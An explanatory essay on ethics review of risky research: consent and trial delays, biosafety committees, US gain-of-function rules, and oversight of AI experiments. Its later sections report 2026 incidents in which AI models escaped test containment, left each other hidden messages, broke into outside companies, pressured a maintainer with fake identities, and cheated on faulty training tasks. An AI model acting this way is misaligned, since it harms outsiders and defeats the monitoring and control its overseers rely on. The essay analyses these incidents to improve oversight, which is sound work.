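| The consent form explains half of the gap in monthly recruitment | 3,800 |
| ISIS-2 was responsible for half of the later rise in use | 3,300 |
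| Both of these changes | 1,900 |
| American hospitals could have matched Britain's recruitment per head of population | 16,300 |

American cardiologists may have had other reasons for recruiting so few patients, such as competing trials or less interest in an old drug. According to *The Aspirin Foundation Scientific Conference*, an Italian trial called GISSI had shown some benefit from streptokinase shortly before ISIS-2 reported. An editorial at the time called for more evidence, but some doctors might have adopted the treatment without waiting for ISIS-2. City Journal gives a range of 3,600 to 10,000 deaths for the estimate. The low figure matches a calculation with a shorter delay, a smaller benefit and less use, but it still assumes the consent form caused the whole delay.

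The eight-month delay came from asking patients for fuller consent, and none of it was spent waiting for a board to review a protocol. Hunter argues that researchers should ask for fuller consent whether or not a regulation requires it. That is a good reason not to blame boards for all of the estimated deaths. But 1,750 words is a lot for someone having a heart attack to read, and a much shorter form might have told patients what they needed to know while losing fewer recruits.

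Hunter calculates that a 77-day wait for review of the same trial would have led to 2,087 deaths. He objects to treating this as typical, because most trials don't discover a treatment that saves so many people, and delaying a trial of a useless drug causes no deaths. He also argues that researchers work on other projects while they wait, so they produce about as much research overall.

The first objection is right, but the second is incomplete. A car factory that adds a week to its assembly line can still finish the same number of cars each day, but every buyer waits a week longer. Similarly, researchers may discover just as many treatments under a slow system, but patients get each one later. This wait leads to deaths only if review is what holds up the trial. A faster board won't help if a hospital is still waiting for a contract or a supply of the drug.

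Some critics go further and argue that the stricter system in place since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands, according to a review of Whitney's book about boards on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Nobody has measured how many deaths the stricter system prevents. Kutz says that millions of Americans join trials each year. If stricter review prevented one death per 10,000 participants, it would save at least 2,000 people a decade, and no existing study could have detected the effect. Delays in testing good treatments almost certainly cause some deaths, but we don't know whether boards prevent more deaths than they cause.

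### Experiments that could settle the matter

The easiest experiment is to send boards protocols with planted faults. If one kind of board catches 80% of the faults and another 60%, about 80 reviews by each kind of board would usually be enough to detect the difference, whereas a study of deaths would need hundreds of thousands of participants. The experiment would show whether boards notice dangers, but not how many of those dangers would have led to injuries.

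In a small undercover test that Kutz describes, his GAO investigators invented a surgical device. *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*, in The Scientist, reports that they modelled it on a real product that the FDA had withdrawn. One board's members thought the study "probably very safe" and approved it unanimously. They didn't check a false claim that the FDA had cleared the device, though a search of the agency's online database would have cast doubt on it. A second board asked for the results of the animal tests that the protocol mentioned, and an employee later called the protocol "junk". A member of the third board called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

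The three boards were not typical, because the investigators had picked ones that asked for less paperwork. The investigators also advertised an invented board, promising "Fast Approval!", and a real company sent it a study involving invasive surgery. At least one company was therefore willing to use a board without checking whether it was competent, or even real.

Coast, the board that approved the device, told Congress that the test was illegal and harmful (Applied Clinical Trials, *Coast IRB Tells Congressional Committee Sting Operation Was Illegal and Harmful*, 2009). The next month, it announced that it would close (Relias Media, *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*). Few boards would volunteer for a test that could lead to their closure. A research group could instead promise not to publish boards' names and ask them to agree in advance to receive a few fake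 protocols at unknown times over a year.

To learn how review affects real studies, which planted faults can't show, an institution could assign protocols at random to lighter or fuller review. The safest way to start would be to take low-risk studies that the law already lets one reviewer approve and send a random half to the full board instead. Researchers could then compare the delays, the number of faults that independent specialists find in the approved protocols, and how well participants understand what they have agreed to. Unexpected injuries would probably be too rare to compare. Nicholls and colleagues had found no such trial by 2014, and none was described in GAO's 2023 report or at the 2024 meeting.

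When institutions are all going to adopt a new procedure anyway, they can do so in random order. Comparing those that have changed with those that haven't separates the procedure's effect from any general trend in research ethics. The government could have introduced the single-board rule this way, but it set a common deadline for institutions under the Common Rule. The Real-Time IRB procedure would be a good candidate, because Pearce reports only how much faster it was. If universities adopted it in random order and reviewed proposals with planted faults before and after the change, they would learn whether the faster reviews missed more faults.

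## Committees for experiments that could endanger outsiders

Human research boards, however well they work, look mainly for danger to the people in a study. An experiment on a dangerous virus may have no human subjects, but if the virus escapes, it can infect people outside the laboratory. Two other kinds of review in the United States deal with this danger. Institutional biosafety committees check whether a laboratory can safely handle a germ or a genetically altered organism, and some proposals for reviewing AI experiments use them as a model. Federal reviewers examine a much smaller number of experiments that could make a germ more dangerous.

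The painkiller trial can injure at most 200 volunteers, but an outbreak has no such limit. If an experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting an outbreak that kills a million people, it would cause an average of 100 deaths a year. Yet the laboratory would have a 99.7% chance of running for 30 years without an outbreak, and its record would then look the same as that of a laboratory 100 times safer. A stopping rule wouldn't help much either, because the first bad result could be the outbreak. Reviewers therefore have to rely on precautions taken before the work starts.

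### Biosafety committees and containment levels

In 1974, when biologists had just learned to combine DNA from different sources, a panel of prominent scientists warned that some of the resulting organisms might be hazardous. Two years later NIH issued guidelines that required the institutions it funds to set up biosafety committees. Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022), an investigation of the system, points out that the guidelines are a condition of funding and do not have the force of law. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed giving oversight to an independent commission, but major scientific organisations rallied to defeat his bill.

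A biosafety committee has at least five members, and at least two must have no other tie to the institution, while the other committees need only one such member. A researcher who wants to alter an organism's genes generally submits a plan to the committee, which looks at the laboratory, the staff's training and the proposed precautions. Its main decision is the containment level, which ranges from level 1, an ordinary laboratory with basic precautions, to level 4, a sealed facility for the deadliest germs.

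Specialists also sort germs into four risk groups by how much they can harm people. The risk group is only a starting point for choosing the containment level, because some procedures expose staff far more than others and a genetic change can make a germ safer or more dangerous. One biosafety professional complained in a recent survey that people now treat risk groups and containment levels as interchangeable.

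The committee therefore mostly decides how to do an experiment safely and leaves others to decide whether it is worth doing. American animal care committees work similarly. This is reasonable for most experiments, since good containment can make the risk tiny, but less satisfactory for the few in which a single containment failure could be disastrous.

Some experiments don't have to go to a biosafety committee. The guidelines cover genetic alteration, so they don't require review of work with an unaltered germ, although most committees review other dangerous biological research too, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. A company that receives no NIH money generally doesn't need a committee. Separate federal regulations have the force of law, but they cover only certain germs and toxins. Boston and Cambridge, in Massachusetts, require a committee wherever anyone does the genetic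 work the guidelines cover, whoever pays for it.

### What happened when outsiders asked for the minutes

In 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran a bioweapons watchdog called the Sunshine Project, asked 390 biosafety committees for their meeting minutes. NIH required committees to give minutes to anyone who asked. Many universities declined, and some did not seem to have an active committee. Hammond told Undark that Utah State University, a centre of research on biological weapons agents, had no record of its committee ever meeting. The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds* describes a Sunshine Project survey of 439 committees, in which fewer than 5% provided what the project considered "adequate" public oversight.

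The Sunshine Project was a campaign group, and a committee can be secretive and still review experiments carefully. GMWatch's *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005) reports that NIH's biotechnology office and the committees replied that many universities had misunderstood guidelines that were open to several interpretations. A misunderstanding could explain why a committee kept its minutes private, but it is a poor explanation for why a committee had none.

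Hammond and Margaret Race, of the SETI Institute, published a wider evaluation in 2008. That February, *Institutional Biosafety Committees*, a CISAC talk at Stanford, presented survey data from hundreds of research institutions over four or five years and reported "serious ongoing problems". This evidence probably overlaps a good deal with Hammond's earlier surveys, so it is not independent confirmation.

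Another group of researchers found better confirmation when they surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010. Undark reports that many of the committees that replied did not train their members, and that many approved research without the full committee's input, which NIH did not allow. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions said they had no formal process for ensuring that relevant experiments reached the committee. Institutions had little reason to report failings they didn't have, and those that didn't reply may have been worse.

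Undark repeated Hammond's test on a small scale in 2021, when it asked eight institutions in the New York area for minutes and for permission to attend a meeting. After six weeks, none had sent minutes. Four eventually did, and a fifth had them ready after nearly five months. But the three meetings Undark observed were encouraging. At Columbia University, for example, a community member questioned whether a laboratory that wanted to study two coronaviruses had adequate procedures to keep them apart. The committees that let a reporter in may have been better than the others, but they show that a committee can be opaque and still review research carefully.

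NIH has sometimes intervened. Around 2007 it found that Virginia Tech's committee wasn't working properly and made it re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus. Zach Adelman, who later chaired the committee, said researchers had been used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping". He had to tell senior colleagues that their work fell short while he was seeking tenure, which also required senior colleagues' approval. He came to think that a committee can be effective if it has a committed chair and strong support from the university.

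NIH does not look for such failures systematically. Jessica Tucker, an NIH official, told Undark that the agency doesn't audit the committees because "that isn't really our role as a funder". Institutions can increasingly hire a company to run their committee, and by 2022 three companies ran more than 1,000 committees. One of them, Advarra, aimed to review biosafety proposals within six business days. It also reviews a large share of American drug trials. Another company charged about $6,000 a year and ran more than 500 committees with 37 full-time employees. Like commercial boards for human research, these companies are suspected of being lenient towards clients. Advarra replies that its pay does not depend on the decision and that rubber-stamping would ruin its reputation.

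### Federal review of the most dangerous experiments

Biosafety committees were originally meant to prevent accidents. "Dual-use" research raises a further problem, because its results could help medicine or help someone cause harm. In 2011 scientists in the United States and the Netherlands set off a long dispute by altering bird flu viruses. US policies issued in 2012 and 2014 then required extra review of work that involved any of 15 listed germs and toxins and could produce any of seven listed effects. In 2017 the government added a review within the federal health department for proposals to make a germ more capable of causing a pandemic.

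These reviewers consider what others might do with the knowledge, which boards for human research are told to disregard. The pandemic review also covered whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question, so on paper it was more complete than the test a biosafety committee applies.

In its first five years or so, the review handled about three projects, all on influenza, and blocked none of them outright. According to *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), the government's own biosecurity advisers concluded in 2023 that the policies captured only a small fraction of the relevant work. This suggests that the number was not low only because such experiments are rare or because researchers avoided proposing them. The advisers also criticised the lack of transparency.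 The review could examine only what the funding agency referred to it, and the agency relied heavily on what researchers wrote in their proposals.

A dispute at Boston University in October 2022 exposed this weakness. Researchers there had combined parts of two variants of the COVID-19 virus and posted a paper reporting that the hybrid killed 80% of infected mice. An official at the NIH institute that funded some of the team's work said the team had neither cleared the experiment with the institute nor described it in grant applications. The university replied that it had no duty to do either, because the government's money had paid only for tools and techniques that the team also used in this experiment.

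They also disagreed about whether the experiment had made a virus more dangerous. The original virus killed all the mice in the same kind of test, while the omicron variant killed none. The hybrid was deadlier than omicron but less deadly than the original, and the university compared it with the original. A rule against making a germ "more dangerous" doesn't settle the case unless it specifies which parent virus to compare the hybrid with.

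The university's biosafety committee had approved the experiment, and so had the Boston Public Health Commission, whose independent committee must approve all work in the city at containment levels 3 and 4. The university was also unusually open, and posted all its biosafety minutes online. Local reviewers had judged that the laboratory could contain the virus, but their approval did not prompt anyone to ask the federal reviewers whether the experiment should happen. The lists didn't help either, because none of the 15 germs and toxins was a coronavirus.

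### The rules since May 2025

A broader federal policy, published in 2024, was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement within 120 days and suspended federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" work, meaning work that makes a germ more harmful. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, came more than 14 months after the order and replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024.

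The new policy no longer relies on a list of germs. Research with any germ or biological toxin is now "dangerous", and ineligible for federal money, if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making the germ spread more easily, and it must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". Research that might meet this definition can get federal money only after a single new federal body reviews it and confirms that it does not.

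An application now passes through several hands:

1. The researcher decides whether the work might meet the definition and attests to the answer in writing. The institution certifies that the answer is correct.
2. If the answer is yes, the researcher and a review committee at the institution analyse the risks and benefits. If the agency is considering funding the work, they also write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks.
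3. The federal body reviews these documents, within 90 days if practicable, and makes a recommendation to the funding agency.
4. If the agency funds the work, the institution's committee checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan. A researcher who finds that the work may have become "dangerous" must halt it immediately and report it within 24 hours.

The duty to halt improves on an annual form, although it relies on the researcher to notice the problem. The institution's committee is a less convincing check. It must have at least five members with scientific expertise and no conflicts of interest in the work, but community members are optional, and the committee writes its assessment with the researcher it is reviewing.

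The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter regulation of such work, thinks the new policy could prove too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, sees it as an attempt to scare researchers away from infectious disease altogether. Her view has some support, since about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. All 40 remain suspended until agencies issue guidance and set up the new reviews. The policy gives two deadlines for that guidance, November 2026 in one passage and January 2027 in another.

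The old list missed the coronavirus in Boston, though researchers could at least check whether a germ was on it. The new definition can cover a germ that nobody has seen before, but researchers have to guess how a reviewer will read "significant". While the government was drafting the previous policy, the Institute for Progress' *Mitigating Risks from Dual-Use Research* (2023) proposed reducing such guesswork by setting numerical thresholds for common germs where possible, and having a team of forecasters at NIH estimate the chance that an experiment would cross them.

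### When researchers must flag their own work

Every version of these rules has depended on researchers to recognise when their own work is dangerous. They know the experiment best, but they have the most to lose from a delay, and they may overlook a risk that an outsider would see. The Institute for Progress wanted institutions to make the judgement instead, partly because laboratories often don't follow the methods they propose for spotting such work. The 2026 policy still starts with the researcher's judgement, but adds checks by the institution and the funding agency. The federal body may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of the "no" answers each year.

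Suppose researchers submit 10,000 proposals, of which 50 need federal review, and they flag 30 of the 50. The other 20 are among the 9,970 "no" answers. If nobody else notices them, auditors checking a quarter of those answers would read about 2,500 proposals and find about five of the 20. That is a lot of reading for five proposals, but the auditors could also use the result to estimate that researchers had missed about 20 in all, which no previous federal review could have done. They could then concentrate on the kinds of laboratory where they found the mistakes. However, the policy sets only a maximum for the audit, so the federal body could comply without auditing anything.

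The penalties may change how researchers answer. An institution or researcher that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. The penalties apply to failing to recognise dangerous work as well as to lying about it. Researchers who are unsure therefore have a strong reason to flag the work or choose a safer topic. Flagging is useful, but changing topic is useful only if the original experiment wasn't worth its risk. Punishing honest mistakes also discourages people from admitting them.

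Some work remains outside the prohibition. An institution that receives federal life sciences money must check all its research against the definition, but it only has to report privately funded cases once a year. If Boston University was right about who paid for its experiment, the new policy would not have required federal approval in advance. Institutions with no federal funding are "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures. Congress would have to pass a law to cover them, as *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States* points out. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work either, including software that designs new germs, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. A group of federal agencies will monitor developments that involve both biology and AI.

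### NIH's plan for biosafety committees

NIH is separately rewriting the guidelines for biosafety committees. It published a draft in August 2026 and took comments until October 19. A comparison by NIH (2026) sets out the main changes.

| | Current guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material | Also unaltered germs that cause human disease, toxins and prions |
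| Approval by one member or a small group | Not allowed | Allowed for listed kinds of lower-risk work |
| Lowering the containment level | NIH must approve | NIH must approve first requests for germs in the two highest risk groups; the committee can approve most others |
| Incident reports | Available through freedom of information requests | Posted on the institution's website |
| Genetically altered plants | Covered | Not covered |

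The short route is better designed here than in animal research, where a committee can use it for even the most painful experiments. Here it is open mainly to work in listed lower-risk categories, and a reviewer can still send a proposal to the full committee. The full draft, in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would also let institutions report near-misses confidentially to a new national data centre. NIH could not use these reports to punish an institution unless someone had caught an infection or a germ had escaped. Near-misses are much more common than outbreaks, so they could reveal a weak laboratory long before its record of outbreaks did.

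Biosafety professionals had asked for several of these changes. ABSA International (2026), their main professional association in the United States, surveyed people in the field in 2025 and 2026 and published their comments with the number of "likes" each received. The respondent with the most popular comment, which got 12 likes, asked for standard procedures, a single lead agency, and biosafety committees with the same power as the boards for human and animal research. The same respondent warned against administrators with no laboratory experience "rubber stamping" approvals. Another, who had moved from military research to a university, compared the person who both recruits star scientists and oversees compliance to a fox guarding the hen house.

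The comments can't show how common any problem is, because respondents chose whether to comment, the numbers of likes are small, and biosafety officers stand to gain from rules that give them more authority. They are still useful as complaints from people who run the system, and they match what outsiders had found. Two of the comments with nine likes concerned NIH itself. One was that NIH should check how effective each committee is and consider safety records when it awards grants. The other was that oversight should move to agencies with regulatory power, because NIH's rules don't cover research at institutions it doesn't fund.

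The draft would give NIH only partial oversight. NIH would have to approve a written assurance from each institution, valid for up to four years, and publish a yearly summary of incidents. The draft would cover privately funded research at any institution that receives NIH money, but not at a company that receives none. Its list of NIH's duties does not include routine audits, so NIH would still learn of most failures from the institutions responsible for them.

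## How risky AI experiments are reviewed now

A company that wants to test whether its AI model can break into computers can usually decide for itself whether to go ahead, while a biologist who wants to alter a dangerous germ usually needs a committee's approval first. Some AI experiments do go before an ethics board, depending mostly on whom they could hurt.

| Who could be harmed | Example | Who must approve the experiment |
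|---|---|---|
| Participants | An AI model secretly argues with people online to see whether it can change their minds | A human research ethics board, if the rules cover the study |
| Outsiders | An AI model under test breaks into another company's computers | Usually nobody outside the laboratory |
| The AI system itself | Researchers train a model in a way that would distress it, if it can feel distress | Nobody |

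### Covert persuasion on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran an experiment on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They wanted to know how persuasive AI models are outside a laboratory. The models wrote more than 1,700 comments, which the researchers posted from accounts that appeared to belong to people. Some comments were written as if by a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. For some users, the researchers first used another model to guess their age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their old posts. In its instructions, they falsely stated that these users had given informed consent.

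A faculty ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024. According to the university, the committee considered the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers didn't tell its users about the experiment until it was over. They could ignore the committee's advice because it wasn't binding. Swiss law requires ethics approval for research on human disease and the workings of the body, and this study of arguments on Reddit was neither.

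The forum's moderators complained to the university and made the experiment public in April 2025. They also objected that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments after the review without going back to the committee. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks minimal. After a public outcry and a legal threat from Reddit, the researchers decided not to publish. The university said its committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

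The researchers' best defence is that people argue differently when they know they may be talking to a machine, and that propagandists won't ask for permission either. The researchers also read each comment before posting it. But the moderators pointed out that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had measured its models' persuasiveness using the forum's old posts, without deceiving anyone there. The committee evidently noticed the main problems but had no power to make the researchers act on them. A committee with binding authority might still have approved the study, because US boards can waive consent for low-risk studies that depend on deception.

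### Flawed code for Linux

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip security flaws into Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the world's servers. They sent flawed changes to its maintainers under false names, and planned to warn them before any flaw reached the software. Though not an AI experiment, it raised the same question about outsiders. Wu and Lu didn't consult the university's review board beforehand because they didn't think they were studying people. When they asked later, the board agreed that this was not human research.

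That decision is defensible under the federal definition of a human subject. Wu and Lu said they were studying how the project handles proposed changes and that they collected no personal information. A critic could answer that they sent misleading messages to real people and recorded the responses, which looks a lot like an experiment on people. But even a board that agreed would have weighed only the risk to the maintainers, because the risk to everyone who depends on a computer running Linux was outside its remit.

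In April 2021 a senior Linux developer banned contributions from the whole university, and his colleagues rechecked hundreds of its past changes. Wu and Lu withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had already accepted. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board later reported that reviewers had caught or ignored every invalid change. The experiment did no known damage to the software, but other people spent many hours confirming that.

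### Stanford's review of wider effects

Stanford University has built a separate review for harms to society, including the long-range effects that review boards should not consider under US regulations. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Ethics and society review*. Researchers who apply to a participating grant programme must write a statement of how their project could harm society or particular groups, and what they will do about it. A panel of academics from several disciplines reads the statement and may ask for a better plan. The researchers don't get the money until they complete the review.

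In its first year, the panel worked with a large AI grant programme. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, misuse of the results, and unrepresentative data. All the researchers who answered a survey were willing to submit future projects to the panel, and 58% said it had influenced their project's design. The survey was small, so the true share could be from 37% to 77%. Researchers may also have answered favourably because the panel would review their next proposal, and the design changes didn't necessarily make the projects safer. Still, this is better evidence than most ethics boards have that their reviews change the research, not just the paperwork. Stanford has since extended the scheme to other grant programmes, including some for environmental and social research.

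The scheme works because the researchers need the funding. It cannot constrain a company that pays for its own experiments, and companies run most of the tests that could endanger outsiders.

### Harm to the AI system

No existing board has to consider harm to an AI model, because the rules on research subjects cover only people and animals. This gap matters only if models might have interests. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will matter morally in the near future, and that companies should start assessing their models for signs of this. Sceptics reply that a model's account of its own feelings is poor evidence, because the model learned to write from people who have feelings.

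For now, companies decide for themselves whether to run risky AI experiments. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started a research programme on model welfare in 2025 and gave some models a way to end abusive conversations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a later experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty tasks that it could pass by cheating. After training, the model would attack other computers to get a high score. The researchers tested it only in simulations, in which another AI model generated the results of its actions, so the attacks could not reach any real system. A reviewer might also have to judge whether the training wronged the model, which is much harder because nobody has a scale for that like the ones animal care committees use for pain.

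### Tests that reached outsiders in 2026

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can hack computers, partly to learn what protections it needs. In a reduced-safeguard test, they switch off some of the usual protections, because a model that refuses to try would seem less capable than it is. The safety of the test then depends on containment, as it does in research on dangerous germs. Within two weeks in summer 2026, three organisations disclosed that models had attacked outsiders during tests.

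| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but the models found a way out | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Monitoring of the tests | Existing monitors did not cover them | Mostly checks of a sample afterwards | General network security only |
| How staff found out | A security alert | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | A security alert |
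| When the tests stopped | 12 days after they had resumed | About three months after the earliest incident | Three days after the activity began |

OpenAI was testing several models, including a powerful one that it never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says models that were supposed to work separately found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet during training in May. An internal team noticed some of this late that month. According to a technical report by OpenAI, a security alert on 27 June led staff to one of the hacking tests, but the on-call responders advised staff that they didn't need to stop it. On 4 July the models' activity caused an outage. Staff closed the gaps they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July.

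The leaders who handled that response did not know how the models had been communicating or why it mattered. The models soon got out again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer checking whether the attack had affected its own data. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its tests until 20 July.

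OpenAI's public summary does not name anyone who approved the test set-up. The company has a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff, which assesses models and their safeguards, and a board committee that oversees safety. According to the technical report, the company's safety governance processes covered the investigation and the remedies. OpenAI's decision to resume on 7 July was in effect a second approval, made while the people handling the incident lacked the most important facts. The company has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests the old rules were unclear.

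Someone who examined the design beforehand could also have asked whether the models could pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the models discussed in their unauthorised messages during the attack. OpenAI could have found the unsolved tasks in its earlier results, though it is only obvious in hindsight that models might respond to an impossible task by attacking another company.

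The missing protections also mattered, since OpenAI later found that its ordinary ChatGPT set-up can make this kind of attack more than 100 times less likely. This is a strong reason to improve containment when the protections are off. It is a weaker reason to avoid tests with reduced safeguards, because the ordinary set-up could have hidden the ability OpenAI was trying to measure.

### A mistake that went unnoticed for months

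OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. The six runs made up three incidents, each involving a different organisation, the earliest in April. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day the review began, and contacted the three organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed the attacks.

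A contractor called Irregular ran the test environment. Because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access when the connection was open. Anthropic accepts that either company could have caught this by checking the connections beforehand or watching the logs.

The false instruction also weakened another protection, the models' own judgement. As in Zurich, researchers had told a model something untrue that made a harmful action look acceptable. The Claude models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. One older model carried on even after recognising that its target was real. A newer one stopped when it recognised this, so the model rather than the staff ended the attack in that incident.

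OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had also attacked a real website from Irregular's test environment. Faulty arrangements at one contractor had therefore affected two leading AI companies. American drug trials face the same kind of risk, because two companies review so many of them.

Break-ins occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A committee that considered only a single run would reasonably call that risk remote, but if every run carried it, the chance of at least one break-in would be 35% over 10,000 runs and 99.8% over 141,006. The real risk was less evenly spread, because four of the six runs used the same scenario, in which the invented target shared its name with a real company's website. A reviewer would therefore need to know how many times the researchers will run a test and what each scenario contains.

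### A risk that was acceptable for older models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests companies' models, had deliberately allowed internet access. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI wanted the models to be able to download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. In late July it ran one exercise 122 times across seven models. In ten of the runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those ten, or about one in five of its 43 runs.

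In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. This resembles what Wu and Lu did to Linux, except that no researcher had planned it or was ready to warn anyone. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI reacted fastest of the three organisations, ending every run within an hour of the security alert on 28 July. But the alert came from a general system that detects unusual data transfers, and a model that caused harm without moving much data might not have triggered it.

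AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models. It says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. American animal experiments at least get a full review every three years, but a new AI model can make an approval out of date in months. AISI has no model to sell, so commercial pressure probably doesn't explain its mistake.

### What the laboratories changed

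Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them under new conditions. It has asked every organisation that tests these models with reduced protections against hacking to commit to the following practices:

- Before a test, the testers confirm that the environment has no unintended way out and that the model can actually complete the task.
- The instructions state which targets and actions are allowed. They should say "You should not access the internet", which remains a valid instruction even if someone has left the connection open.
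- A monitor that knows these limits watches every run. If the model goes beyond them, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

A good review committee would ask for much of this in a protocol, but here Anthropic wrote the conditions itself and can relax them. Anthropic also allows for tests that need internet access, if it can work out with the testers how to detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits.

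OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. A severe alert pages staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the experiment if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This works like a stopping rule in a drug trial. It reverses the approach taken on 27 June, when responders let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. An experiment may still run for more than 30 minutes before it is paused, because sending the alert has its own 30-minute target.

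OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company improved that monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so a different kind of incident could be harder to catch.

AISI now makes staff justify internet access for each test. It is also adding live monitoring and checks that models can solve the tasks as intended. In an October update on its security changes, AISI acknowledged it still had work to do.

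### Warnings that reviewers dismissed

Monitoring helps only if people act on the warnings. Anthropic also uses automated monitors to look for faults in its training tasks, such as tasks that a model can pass by cheating. It found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the monitors' warnings as false alarms, so faulty tasks stayed in training longer. These reviewers were not involved in the hacking tests, but Anthropic suspects that faulty tasks made its models more willing to misbehave and so contributed to the incidents.

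Workload was probably part of the problem. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its system could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use, and reinstated them only after repairs.

False alarms tempt reviewers to dismiss warnings. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tasks are faulty, and a monitor flags 90 of those along with 180 sound ones. Two-thirds of the warnings are then wrong, and a reviewer who gets used to dismissing them will sooner or later dismiss a correct one. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning, which should catch more faults but will also require checking more sound tasks. It expects to make the warnings more accurate by working with the people who build the tasks.

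### Assessors inside the companies

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face incident, within limits. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR admits that some of its drafting and editing decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

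The investigators examined how the models behaved. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies and the earlier incidents in training. Most public information about which staff saw which warning therefore comes from OpenAI.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst of the 44 incidents it has documented. In these incidents, models from major developers did things like acting against their users' intentions or faking results. METR might well get some of the investigative work, but its proposal would fill the gap that its own brief left.

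Both companies later agreed to more permanent arrangements. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access as its employees. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions to their reports but can't block publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined area of work. The four organizations publish their own findings, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

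Someone working inside a company may notice things that a committee would never find in a form, such as a warning that one team hasn't passed on to another. An assessor at OpenAI on 7 July might have asked what the models had been doing before the outage. But an assessor who has only access and a right to publish can't refuse an experiment, so OpenAI could still have resumed the tests. The companies also chose these assessors, and Neuralink left its university's committee, which shows how easily a company can leave a reviewer it finds inconvenient.

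### Whether European law covers laboratory tests

Regulators can investigate AI companies without being invited. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission sent them questions in October and was still assessing the replies in early December. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales under the EU's AI Act. This power took effect after the incidents, but the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models had by then applied for a year.

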